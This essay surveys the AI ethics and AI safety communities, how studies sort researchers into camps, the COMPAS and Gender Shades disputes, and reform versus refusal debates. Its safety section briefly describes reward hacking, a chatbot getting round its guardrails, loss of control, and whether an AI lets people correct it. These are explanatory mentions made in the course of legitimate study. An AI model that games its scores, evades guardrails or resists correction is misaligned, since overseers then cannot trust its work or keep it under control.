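# AI Ethics and AI Safety: Who Belongs to Each Camp and Whether the Division Holds

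## The two camps as usually drawn, and four tests of the division

AI ethics and AI safety are fields of research and advocacy about the harms that artificial intelligence can do. AI ethics deals with fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI systems. AI safety deals with preventing accidents, misuse and loss of human control, above all in very capable future systems. Both fields took shape from the mid-2010s, as AI systems came into wide use. Journalists, officials and many of the researchers speak of two camps, one worried about harm AI does to people today and the other about harm it may do to everyone later.

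Outsiders may see no difference between AI ethics and AI safety. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recounts that the quantum-computing expert Scott Aaronson thought the two names were near-synonyms until a few months before he went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022. By that November, Aaronson was telling an audience in Texas that the two communities "despise each other".

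### The usual picture

In the usual picture, an AI ethics researcher takes a system already in use and asks whom it treats badly. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) traces the field to studies which found that face-analysis software made more mistakes on some groups than on others and that a health-care algorithm referred too few Black patients. Another standard problem is lack of recourse, as when a bank's model turns down a loan and the applicant can neither find out why nor appeal. Researchers in this field tend to look for causes outside the model, such as the unequal records it learned from, so they ask for audits, regulation and a say for the people affected, as well as better code. Their main conferences are FAccT (the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society). Well-known organisations include the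 AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute.

AI safety researchers ask what happens when a system becomes more capable than the people who check it. One problem they study is reward hacking, in which a system trained by scoring its behaviour learns a trick that raises the score without getting the task done. Another is scalable oversight, or how to supervise work that is too long or too difficult for people to judge directly. Both lines of work respond to the fear that a system far beyond human ability might act against human interests and that nobody could stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky did much to spread this fear. The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute press the concern in public, and much of the technical work goes on inside companies that build these systems, such as Anthropic.

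Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, describe both stereotypes in order to argue against them. In the caricature, ethics people think that the problems are social and that the excitement about recent AI is overdone, and they reject effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Safety people think that the problems are technical and the excitement is justified, and they came to the subject through effective altruism. Bristow and her co-authors also object to the labels. "Ethics" misleads because some of the most prominent moral philosophers working on AI belong to the other side. "Safety" misleads if it refers only to extinction, since a person harmed by a biased system isn't safe either. "Near-term" makes the ethics group sound short-sighted, although the problems it works on will last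 a long time. Their later version, *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (2024), calls the fields "two overlapping communities".

### Alignment, existential risk and responsible AI

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue intended goals and values. The glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whose intentions count, since they may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control and ethics researchers as a problem of justice. Working on alignment therefore doesn't settle which camp a researcher belongs to. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) sometimes treats alignment as a third camp and sometimes as part of either of the other two.

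An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. The word "permanent" matters because people use "loss of control" loosely. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss-of-control events from public information, an AI policy practitioner calls the term "poorly defined to date", and a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails technically qualifies, though nobody considers that an existential risk. Bengio and colleagues keep the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, which is much closer to an existential risk.

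Companies use the term "responsible AI" for their internal work on the fairness, safety, privacy and review of their AI products. Some academics use it more broadly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, use it to cover both camps. The company meaning is more useful for sorting people because it refers to a job that people hold.

### Who belongs depends on the rule

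Ana, a hypothetical researcher, tests language models for racial bias and publishes at NeurIPS, a general machine-learning conference. Her grant comes from a foundation that mostly funds work on catastrophic risk. She calls herself a machine-learning researcher, and in 2023 she signed an open letter about the dangers of advanced AI. Her subject places her in AI ethics, her funding and the letter place her in AI safety, and her conference and self-description place her in neither.

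People who study the two fields meet Ana's problem thousands of times over, and they have solved it in different ways.

Silva and Oduro, who argue that AI safety neglects racism, sort papers by subject. They had a language model read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences and apply written definitions, which they call their main design decision. Papers on social bias in language models count as ethics unless they treat it mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced systems, so Ana's papers would be ethics by definition. Silva and Oduro deliberately chose a narrow definition of safety, the one companies use to decide which risks trigger action: misalignment, misuse, loss of control, mass-casualty weapons and catastrophe. Work on the robustness of ordinary models goes into a separate class.

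Roytburg and Miller also sort by subject, but they use lists of 114 safety and 102 ethics keywords, and they count robustness and explainability as safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sort ethics papers by conference, counting everything at FAccT and AIES. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so for safety papers they combined an earlier collection with the output of 35 labs and individual researchers.

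| Study | Rule | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | written definitions, one class per paper | 4,226 | 2,182 | not possible |
| Roytburg and Miller | keywords | 2,959 | 2,874 | 609 |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | conference for ethics, prior collection and labs for safety | 1,775 | 1,780 | not possible |

The counts also use different collections of papers, so their rules explain only part of the spread. Still, ethics is nearly twice the size of safety by one count and about the same size by the other two. The conference rule misses especially many papers. By Silva and Oduro's definitions, 65.8% of ethics papers appeared at general machine-learning and language-technology conferences, which a count of FAccT and AIES papers excludes.

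The division is less clear among authors than among papers. Only 9.5% of the papers Roytburg and Miller studied mix keywords from both lists, but 51.0% of authors with at least two papers count as mixed. This is partly because a single keyword from the other list, in any of their papers, is enough to classify an author as mixed.

One could ask researchers which camp they belong to. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers, requiring only that they identify themselves as working on AI safety or ethics. The survey then offered four areas instead of two camps because some disciplines fit neither camp. Of the respondents, 32 chose technical, 26 sociotechnical, 25 governance and 10 normative. People know their own loyalties, but their answers depend on the options offered, and these answers don't show who would have chosen "ethics" and who "safety".

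Funding is easier to check. Michel Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* puts the spending of Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy) on risks from advanced AI at more than $530 million since 2016. Most of the funder's money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A list of its grants would include much of the safety camp, but also Justen's employer, a centre for AI journalism, as Justen discloses. The list would help little in classifying people who live on a university salary, and 70.9% of the respondents in Bo and colleagues' survey work in academia.

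The signatures on the 2023 open letters are public and dated, but they show only that a person agreed with a particular text at the time, and the heads of several AI companies also signed.

Any of these rules can also change while a person's work stays the same. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. Bengio and colleagues dropped all four topics in 2026 to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. A scholar of copyright in training data was therefore within the scope of the field's best-known reference work in January 2025 but outside it in February 2026. Other documents have a broader scope. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers the assessment of "downstream impact" in the same chapter as the assessment of loss-of-control risk.

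### Four tests

The question of whether there are two camps contains several separate questions, and their answers may differ. For example, two groups of scholars might never write a paper together and still worry about the same things. Four tests address these questions separately: assignment, separation, opposed concern and completeness.

The assignment test is whether a stated rule can place people in the camps. Suppose two rules, one based on research subject and the other on self-description, each put half of 100 invented researchers in each camp. Unrelated rules would still agree on about 50 people by chance. Agreement on 90 would mean that both rules track a real difference, while agreement on 55 would be barely better than chance. Cohen's kappa measures this as the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. It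 is 0.8 for the 90 and 0.1 for the 55. High agreement supports a two-camp division, but having many people stuck in the middle counts against it.

Publication data, surveys that let people describe themselves, career histories and the historical record can all help assign people to a camp. Publication data are better at classifying papers than at classifying people, and they miss anyone who doesn't publish, including much of the policy world. The historical record can show whether the founders of each field thought they were starting separate fields, but that doesn't determine where people who joined later belong.

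The test of separation is whether the camps work apart. The usual measure is homophily, the share of ties, such as co-authorships, that link members of the same group. A raw percentage is easy to misread because it depends on the camps' relative sizes. If 90 safety researchers and 10 ethics researchers picked co-authors at random, about 82% of the pairs would fall within one camp, since most of the possible pairs consist of two safety researchers. With 50 in each camp, the figure would be about 49%. A homophily of 83% is therefore strong evidence of separation if the camps are equal in size, but not if they are very lopsided. Roytburg and Miller found a homophily of 83.1%. To estimate what chance alone would produce, they shuffled the labels at random over the same network 1,000 times, and their figure was well above the shuffled results.

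Homophily far above chance supports the division, and mixing at about the chance rate counts against it. But engineers may co-author with engineers, and lawyers with lawyers, regardless of their views on AI. If the excess over chance disappears when engineers are compared only with engineers, the division is between professions and the camps are a side effect. This is a real possibility, because Bo and colleagues found that technical researchers collaborate across disciplines less than others do. The main evidence on separation is publication data, along with career histories, which can show whether people change sides and take their colleagues with them. Interviews and case studies can reveal contact that never leads to a paper, such as a shared office or a regular phone call, but only for the few people they cover.

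The opposed-concern test checks whether people who worry more about present harms worry less about existential risk, as the two-camp picture requires. For example, four hypothetical people might rate their worry about each out of ten, with present harms first. Ratings of 9 and 2, 8 and 3, 3 and 8, and 2 and 9 would fit the picture. Ratings of 9 and 8, 8 and 9, 3 and 2, and 2 and 3 would not, because the division would then be between people who worry about AI and people who don't. The picture also fails if the two ratings are unrelated.

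The wording of the question matters most when testing whether people who worry about one set of harms worry less about the other. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told *Rolling Stone* in 2023 that smarter-than-human AI was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", but a person can rank one threat above another and still worry a lot about both. A survey that forces people to choose will exaggerate the opposition, so people need to rate each concern separately. Views on funding also need a separate question. Many in AI ethics argue that attention to extinction draws funds away from harms already happening, and someone could accept that argument and still fear extinction. The opposition might also run only one way. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas think the main difference between the camps is that ethics people give uncontrollable AI a negligible chance,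 which leaves safety people free to care about bias as much as anyone. The most suitable evidence is surveys and experiments, with both researchers and the public. Interviews can explain an answer but not show how common it is. News coverage is weak evidence because reporters looking for conflict will quote people who disagree.

The completeness test is whether the two camps cover everyone who matters. It can come out either way unless someone first decides who matters. Suppose the rule is "anyone a parliament calls as a witness on AI", and a hypothetical committee hears 20 people. If 9 come from ethics, 8 from safety and 3 from elsewhere, two camps are a fair summary. If the split is 5, 4 and 11, they aren't, and it matters who the 11 are. They might be trust and safety staff, who write and enforce the rules against abuse on online platforms and AI services, or AI security researchers, who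 study deliberate attacks on and with AI systems. They may be as concerned about AI as anyone in the two camps.

Other accounts already describe more than two groups. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay from September 2023, treats a group's vocabulary as a clue to its faction and distinguishes the vocabularies of safety, ethics or integrity, security, and economics. The summary of McQue's (2026) NPR guide, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, says the debate is not a clash between two opposing sides. Justen adds accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly and without regulation, and two rival groups around the Trump White House. Accelerationists are a weak counterexample to the division, because a division among people who worry about AI need not include people who don't. Steve Bannon's supporters are a better one, because by Justen's account they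 worry about job loss, child safety and religious values and belong to neither camp.

Justen also leaves some people out. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity, have a well-known position but, in Justen's view, no tribe, because nobody runs conferences or spends millions to build one. They would count as a missing group only if camps are defined by ideas rather than by organisation. Case studies and interviews in particular professions are the best evidence on who is missing. News coverage can show whose views get attention, and comparisons between countries can show whether the names "AI ethics" and "AI safety" mean much outside the United States and Britain.

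## The founding papers and institutions of AI ethics

The people now counted as AI ethicists came from at least four older fields, and some had been working for decades before anyone used the name. The founders lacked the shared training and purpose that would have made the camp easy to recognise, which matters for the assignment test.

### Where the field came from

Computer ethics is the oldest of the four. By the 1980s philosophers and computer scientists were asking who is responsible when a program does harm and what programmers owe the public. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished bias that designers bring in from society, bias that comes from technical decisions, and bias that emerges when people use a system in circumstances its designers didn't foresee. Most of the findings of the 2010s fit one of these categories.

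In science and technology studies, sociologists, historians and political theorists examine how social choices shape machines. A scholar in this field who studied a biased hiring program would ask why the firm automated hiring at all and who gained. Roytburg and Miller list the field among the sources of AI ethics, along with critical theory and applied ethics, and begin their history of AI safety with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Bo and colleagues go further back and trace both camps to partly shared origins in science and technology studies, the ethics of technology and safety engineering.

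Lawyers came to the subject through discrimination and due process. In *The Scored Society* (2014), Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale asked what rights people should have against automated scores. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst then examined how American employment law handles unintentional discrimination. Courts soon faced the same questions. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) discusses *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which a Wisconsin defendant objected to a judge's use of a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing. He argued that the formula was secret, denied him an individual sentence and took his gender into account. The state's Supreme Court let judges keep using the score, with explicit warnings that its accuracy was not fully established and that it measured the risk of groups.

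Fairness research in machine learning is the youngest of the four lineages. Barocas and the computer scientist Moritz Hardt started a workshop on it in 2014 at the conference now called NeurIPS. Their abstract, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, cites a 2014 White House review of big data that warned that automated decisions could discriminate. Barocas worked with both lawyers and computer scientists, so these lineages had people in common from early on.

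### The COMPAS dispute

The new field's best-known argument dates from 2016 and concerns COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) explains how reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained two years of scores through a public-records request, matched them to criminal records, and checked who had faced a new charge within two years. The reporters treated scores of 5 and above as "higher risk".

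| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Higher-risk score among people who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low-risk score among people who did reoffend | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among people with a higher-risk score | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

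ProPublica saw racial bias in the two middle rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to have a lower-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, preferred the last row, where defendants with a higher-risk score reoffended at similar rates in both groups. Its *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, Equivant, objected that ProPublica had ignored the groups' different rates of reoffending, shown in the first row.

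A made-up case shows how a tool can satisfy Northpointe's measure but not ProPublica's. Suppose a tool rates 100 people in Eastville, where 50 will reoffend, and 100 in Westville, where 20 will. In both towns it flags 60% of the future reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. So it flags 50 people in Eastville, 30 rightly and 20 wrongly, and 20 people in Westville, 12 rightly and 8 wrongly. This satisfies Northpointe's measure, because a flagged person is equally likely to reoffend in either town. But the tool wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in Eastville who won't reoffend (40%) and 8 of the 80 in Westville (10%), which is the kind of disparity ProPublica complained about.

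One could even out the wrong flags by raising the number in Westville from 8 to 32. Then only 12 of the 44 people flagged there would reoffend. A flag would mean a 27% chance of reoffending in Westville and a 60% chance in Eastville, and Northpointe would have the stronger complaint.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the general relationship into one equation:

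FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the tool misses, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders it flags. If p differs between two groups and PPV is the same, FPR and FNR can't both be the same. Using COMPAS's overall PPV (61%) and FNR (37%) for both groups and changing only p gives false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. A tool with the same PPV and FNR for both groups would therefore still produce about three-quarters of the gap that ProPublica found, because the groups' reoffending rates differ.

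Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. They set three conditions: a score of 70% should mean a 70% chance of reoffending in each group, the average score of reoffenders should be the same in each group, and so should the average score of non-reoffenders. All three can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at equal rates. The proof applies to human judges as well as software.

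*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still retells the dispute ten years later and concludes that both sides were right. That is true of their numbers, but Northpointe also concluded that there was no racial bias, which equal PPV across groups can't establish. The outcome variable is a new criminal charge, so if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the first row of the table contains some of the disputed bias. Separately, Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year files, which inflates the reoffending rates but doesn't change the two error rates.

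The dispute led computer scientists, who had a well-defined mathematical problem and a public dataset, to write many papers on how to trade one definition of fairness against another. Others concluded that the important questions were about bail and policing. Chouldechova, a statistician, wrote that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and went on to study what happens when a higher score brings a harsher penalty.

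### Gender Shades

In the other founding result, an audit called *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a face is male or female. The standard test sets were unsuitable for comparing skin types because 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. So the researchers built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the upper three types as darker. They ran the programs in April and May 2017.

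| Share misclassified | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A customer who saw only the first column might have bought any of the three systems. Breaking the errors down only by skin type or only by gender would also have hidden most of the problem, because Face++ did very well on darker-skinned men.

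To check whether poorer photographs explained the errors on African portraits, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African portraits, which were of good quality and covered the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this group and nobody else. They suggested that the training data may have lacked certain facial shapes or styles of presenting gender, as well as darker skin. The study tested programs that guess gender, which is a different task from recognising a particular person, but campaigners for bans on face recognition have made much use of it.

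"Gender Shades" lists Gebru's employer as Microsoft Research, so one of the two people who audited Microsoft's product worked for the company. This makes it harder to describe AI ethics as a group of outsiders.

### Two conferences in one month

*Gender Shades* appeared at the first FAccT conference, held at New York University's law school in February 2018. According to ACM FAccT, the organisers expected over 450 people for 17 peer-reviewed papers and 6 tutorials. Google, Facebook, the MacArthur Foundation and others helped fund the conference. Its two best-paper awards went to a mathematical study of the trade-offs of fairness and a case study of a child-protection hotline.

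By 2026 the conference had grown to 985 submissions and 325 accepted papers. ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026) sorts the accepted papers by main subject: 115 were about evaluation, 78 about people's experiences with AI systems, 40 about power and practice, 32 about building and deploying systems, 30 about law and policy, and 30 about normative foundations. Moral philosophy in the usual sense is therefore a small part of the leading conference in "AI ethics". The programme chairs describe their subject as "responsible, safe, ethical, and trustworthy computing" and want a "big tent".

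*Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) finds that computer scientists and socially oriented researchers in AI ethics still work within different paradigms, and that the difference shows in where computer scientists choose to publish. This fits Silva and Oduro's count, in which most ethics papers appeared at general technical conferences.

AIES held its first meeting in New Orleans three weeks before FAccT's, and it included people and topics from both camps. The programme, *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2018), lists the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute among the sponsors. The opening panel discussed the consequences of superhuman intelligence. One morning session was about value alignment and included a paper by Ryan Carey on whether an AI system that learns its goals from people will let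 them correct it, a standard problem in AI safety. The next session, with the same chair, was about bias and fairness. That afternoon Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union spoke on AI and civil rights. The programme committee included Stuart Russell, one of the best-known advocates of alignment research.

Sponsorship alone doesn't explain this, since AIES's founding call listed value alignment alongside bias, regulation and job losses. A rule that counts every AIES paper as ethics would include Carey's. The conference has since broadened to include more critical work, and its 2026 call invites papers on "critique, resistance, and refusal" and on the environmental harms of AI.

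### Five institutions

Much of the AI ethics work that reaches the public comes from a few research institutes, which differ in their methods and in whom they try to persuade.

The AI Now Institute is the most openly political of the field's founding institutions. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker launched it at New York University in November 2017 to study the social implications of AI, as NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* reports. It has been independent since mid-2022 and now takes no corporate money. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog unsympathetic to the institute, lists Microsoft Research and DeepMind among its earlier funders, and the Ford, Mozilla and Open Society foundations among its 2024 funders. AI Now's leaders advised the US Federal Trade Commission in 2021, but have since lost some faith in working through government alone. In *Facing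 a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, co-executive director Amba Kak says policy work will fail "unless power is built from below".

The institute has acted on that while still engaging legislators. The institute says its other co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, testified before the US Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, and that in October it co-hosted an event where New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, spoke about AI. Journalists also ask the institute for comment on AI safety. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, was one of ten experts in an autumn 2026 article on the safety debate, which the institute lists among its press coverage.

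Data & Society is closer to a university department. The social scientist danah boyd, then at Microsoft Research, founded it in New York in 2014 with support from Microsoft. Its researchers do fieldwork, such as with Uber drivers. In 2025 they published a study of red-teaming, the practice of attacking an AI system to find its faults. AI safety researchers also do a lot of red-teaming.

Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League in 2016, and it does as much campaigning as research. In 2025 it reported on travellers' experiences of face scans at American airports. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, a year after she lost her job at Google, with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur. DAIR works with people who have first-hand experience of AI's harms, such as the low-paid workers who label training data. Its director of research,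 Alex Hanna, wrote *The AI Con* (2025), a book against exaggerated claims for AI, with the linguist Emily Bender.

The Ada Lovelace Institute in London is the most conventional of the five. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, set it up in 2018 to make data and AI work for society. It writes for ministers and regulators. In 2025 it published a national survey of attitudes to AI with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI.

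An official in London could commission work from the Ada Lovelace Institute but find little use for DAIR. The two institutes would probably agree that a biased welfare algorithm is a scandal, but they would be less likely to agree on whether to repair it.

None of the five has "ethics" in its name, and neither does FAccT. Their founders preferred words such as "justice", "society" and "accountability", probably in part because "ethics" had come to suggest corporate principles that nobody enforces, while many of them wanted laws or a change in who makes the decisions. But a name is weak evidence of what the staff think, and Gebru co-led a Google team called Ethical AI. "AI ethics" is mostly a label that other people find convenient, and members seem to tolerate it more often than they choose it.

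### Founders and later members

A history like this is good at showing who took part, who paid for a conference, and where a founder worked before. This one counts against the idea that the camps were separate from the start, at least at AIES.

The founding record is a much worse guide to who belongs to AI ethics now. A doctoral student who measures bias in language models may never have read Friedman and Nissenbaum or dealt with AI Now. Histories also favour people who founded something or wrote a famous paper, and those in English favour New York and London. Nor does appearing in the record show that someone belongs to AI ethics. Russell served on the first AIES programme committee and the Future of Life Institute helped fund the meeting, yet almost everyone would now place both in AI safety.

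## Reform, abolition and refusal within AI ethics

Suppose a city buys a program that scores benefit claims for likely fraud, and the program flags immigrants far too often. Nearly everyone in AI ethics would object but would ask for different things. Reformists would improve the system by testing it for bias, correcting the data and letting claimants appeal. Abolitionists want to end the practice the system serves, which here means treating people who ask for help as suspects. Refusal means declining to build a system, use it or supply data to it. An engineer might turn down the city's contract, or a caseworker might ignore the scores.

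Reformists can argue that the program will score claims next week even if people object to fraud scoring. Correcting the program would spare some families a wrongly stopped payment next month, while a campaign to end fraud scoring might take years and fail.

Abolitionists reply that a more accurate system can do more harm if the practice itself is harmful. McQuillan (2022), in *Deep Learning and Human Disposability*, gives the example of NarxCare, an American database that scores patients for their risk of misusing opioids. It has counted drugs that people collected for sick dogs, because vets write those prescriptions in the owner's name. It has also treated past sexual abuse as a predictor of addiction. A reformist could remove the dogs' prescriptions from the data. McQuillan objects that the scoring picks out people with complex needs and that doctors then deny them medicine. He thinks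 governments that are short of money use AI to ration help, so in his view a better score would make the rationing more efficient.

The case for refusal is that people can act on it without first winning an argument or an election. In the *Feminist Data Manifest-No*, the best-known statement of refusal, Cifor, Garcia and colleagues pair each refusal with a commitment. For instance, they refuse to assume that data carries the same risks for everyone, and commit to acknowledging how past violence and exploitation left some communities more exposed. They draw on Indigenous feminist thinkers, for whom saying no to an outside authority is also a way of asserting their own. They also draw on the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, whose *Race After Technology* (2019) argues that new technologies can reproduce racial inequality while seeming neutral.

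One person can hold more than one of these views. In *Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair*, Kalluri (2020) proposes asking how AI shifts power, and wants the people described by data to be able to investigate, contest and influence AI, "or to even dismantle it".

Supporters of all three stances can object to voluntary principles. Munn argues in *The uselessness of AI ethics* that the codes companies and governments publish are too vague to apply, isolated from an industry that largely ignores ethics, and without consequences for anyone who breaks them. Green (2022), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, describes "ethics-washing", in which companies adopt the language of ethics to deflect criticism and regulation. Green still wants to keep ethics, and says the real dispute is over what the word covers and who gets to define it.

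### After *Gender Shades*

*Gender Shades* gave both reformists and abolitionists evidence that commercial gender-classification programs misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent their results to the three companies that made the programs in December 2017, about seven weeks before the press reported them, following the computer security custom of warning a company about a flaw before announcing it.

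All three companies released new versions, IBM after 66 days and Microsoft and Face++ after about 190. In August 2018 auditors repeated the test and added two companies.

| | Error gap between darker women and lighter men, May 2017 | Same gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 points |
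| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 points |

This is good evidence for reform. The auditors had not given the test portraits to any company, so the companies could not have trained on them, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker, because nobody knows how those two performed in 2017. Outside checks also mattered. The auditors found an error rate of 17% for darker women, while IBM reported 3.5% on its own copy of the test, counting only the results in which its program was at least 99% confident.

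Making face recognition more accurate required more images of faces. IBM built a dataset from Flickr photos of people who had never agreed to help train such systems. After reports that Google was collecting images of people with dark skin, the activist Malkia Cyril objected that "the goal should not be to improve the accuracy" of such an invasive system, in a statement that appears in MediaJustice's *Google reportedly targeted people with dark skin to improve facial recognition*.

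Hassein (2017) made this objection before *Gender Shades* appeared, in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, which opposed making the software better at recognizing Black people. Zoé Samudzi took up the argument in The Daily Beast's *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep it That Way*. She calls the usual case for accuracy, that it would mean fewer wrongful arrests, well-meaning. But in her view the American prison system doesn't exist mainly to arrest the right people, so Black people who help improve the software are refining a tool that police will use against them.

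Reformists and abolitionists disagree about police facial recognition because even a correct match can do harm. Reformists have in mind a man who spends a night in jail because a program confused him with someone else, which a better program could prevent. Abolitionists are thinking of a woman whom the police correctly identify from a photograph of a protest. A better program would leave her worse off. Error rates can't show which case matters more.

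Campaigners for bans had several successes. San Francisco passed the first ban in 2019, although its police weren't using face recognition at the time, according to MIT Technology Review. More followed in 2020 amid the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Vice's *Facial Recognition Is Racist. Why Aren't More Cities Banning It?* lists Boston, Jackson in Mississippi and Portland in Maine among the cities that banned police use that summer. Portland, Oregon, went furthest by also barring many private uses, and Vermont became the first state to ban police use unless its legislature approved. In June 2020 IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused sales to police for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. Microsoft had nearly closed the accuracy gap in its program two years earlier, so making the program fairer had not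 settled whether police should have it.

The spread of bans then stalled. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 cities with bans by the end of 2020, five more in 2021, and none in 2022 or 2023. New Orleans repealed its ban in July 2022. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) reported that homicides there had risen 67% in two years and that the police chief had asked for the technology back. Vermont loosened its law to allow facial recognition in investigations of child sex crimes.

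Some bans also had gaps from the start. Police in Madison, Wisconsin, told The Markup that officers could still use face recognition that businesses provided (*Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans*, 2021). Police in Austin, Texas, asked a neighbouring department for face matches 13 times, and some of those requests led to arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*.

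Legal reform has spread more widely. Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, counted fifteen states that had limited police use of the technology by the end of 2024, under both Republican and Democratic governments. Campaigners often sought both bans and legal limits. ACLU of Massachusetts' *Worcester passes municipal ban on face surveillance technology* lists the cities whose bans the group had campaigned for, and also describes state rules that would require a warrant for a search.

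Bans on face recognition still happen. *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (Holmes, 2026) describes a public meeting in February 2026 at which Milwaukee's police admitted they were still using the technology while drafting a policy on it. Nadiyah Johnson, a resident, said that "guardrails do not fix the core problem". The police chief banned the technology less than 24 hours later, but only until the department finishes its policy.

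### Refusing generative AI

Since 2025 the most visible refusals have concerned generative AI. In July 2025 Melanie Dusseau, who teaches English in Ohio, and Miriam Reynoldson, a learning designer in Melbourne, started *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025). Its signatories pledge not to use generative AI to mark work or design courses, not to promote products such as ChatGPT or Claude, and not to rewrite the curriculum to accommodate them. Their reasons include exploited labour, copied art, carbon emissions and harm to students' learning.

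Critics called the letter a backward attempt at a ban, but Furze (2025) argues in *The Right to Resist* that it doesn't call for one. The signatories ask schools to respect their right, and their students' right, to refuse the tools, which leaves colleagues free to use them.

Other campaigns make broader or different demands. A June 2025 letter to Dutch universities, *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025), also asks them to reconsider their financial ties with AI companies. *Call For Five-Year Pause on Gen AI in Schools*, a petition, calls for keeping generative AI products away from children until parents, teachers and legislators have had time to study them. Though temporary, this pause is closer to abolition than to refusal, because it would bind teachers who like the tools. In the arts, writers have sent publishers an open letter.

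Documents like these show that a position exists and how its supporters argue for it, but not how many people hold it. The educators' letter had 1,467 signatures, a tiny share of the world's teachers, but many who agree with it will never have seen it. People who write manifestos also tend to feel more strongly than their colleagues.

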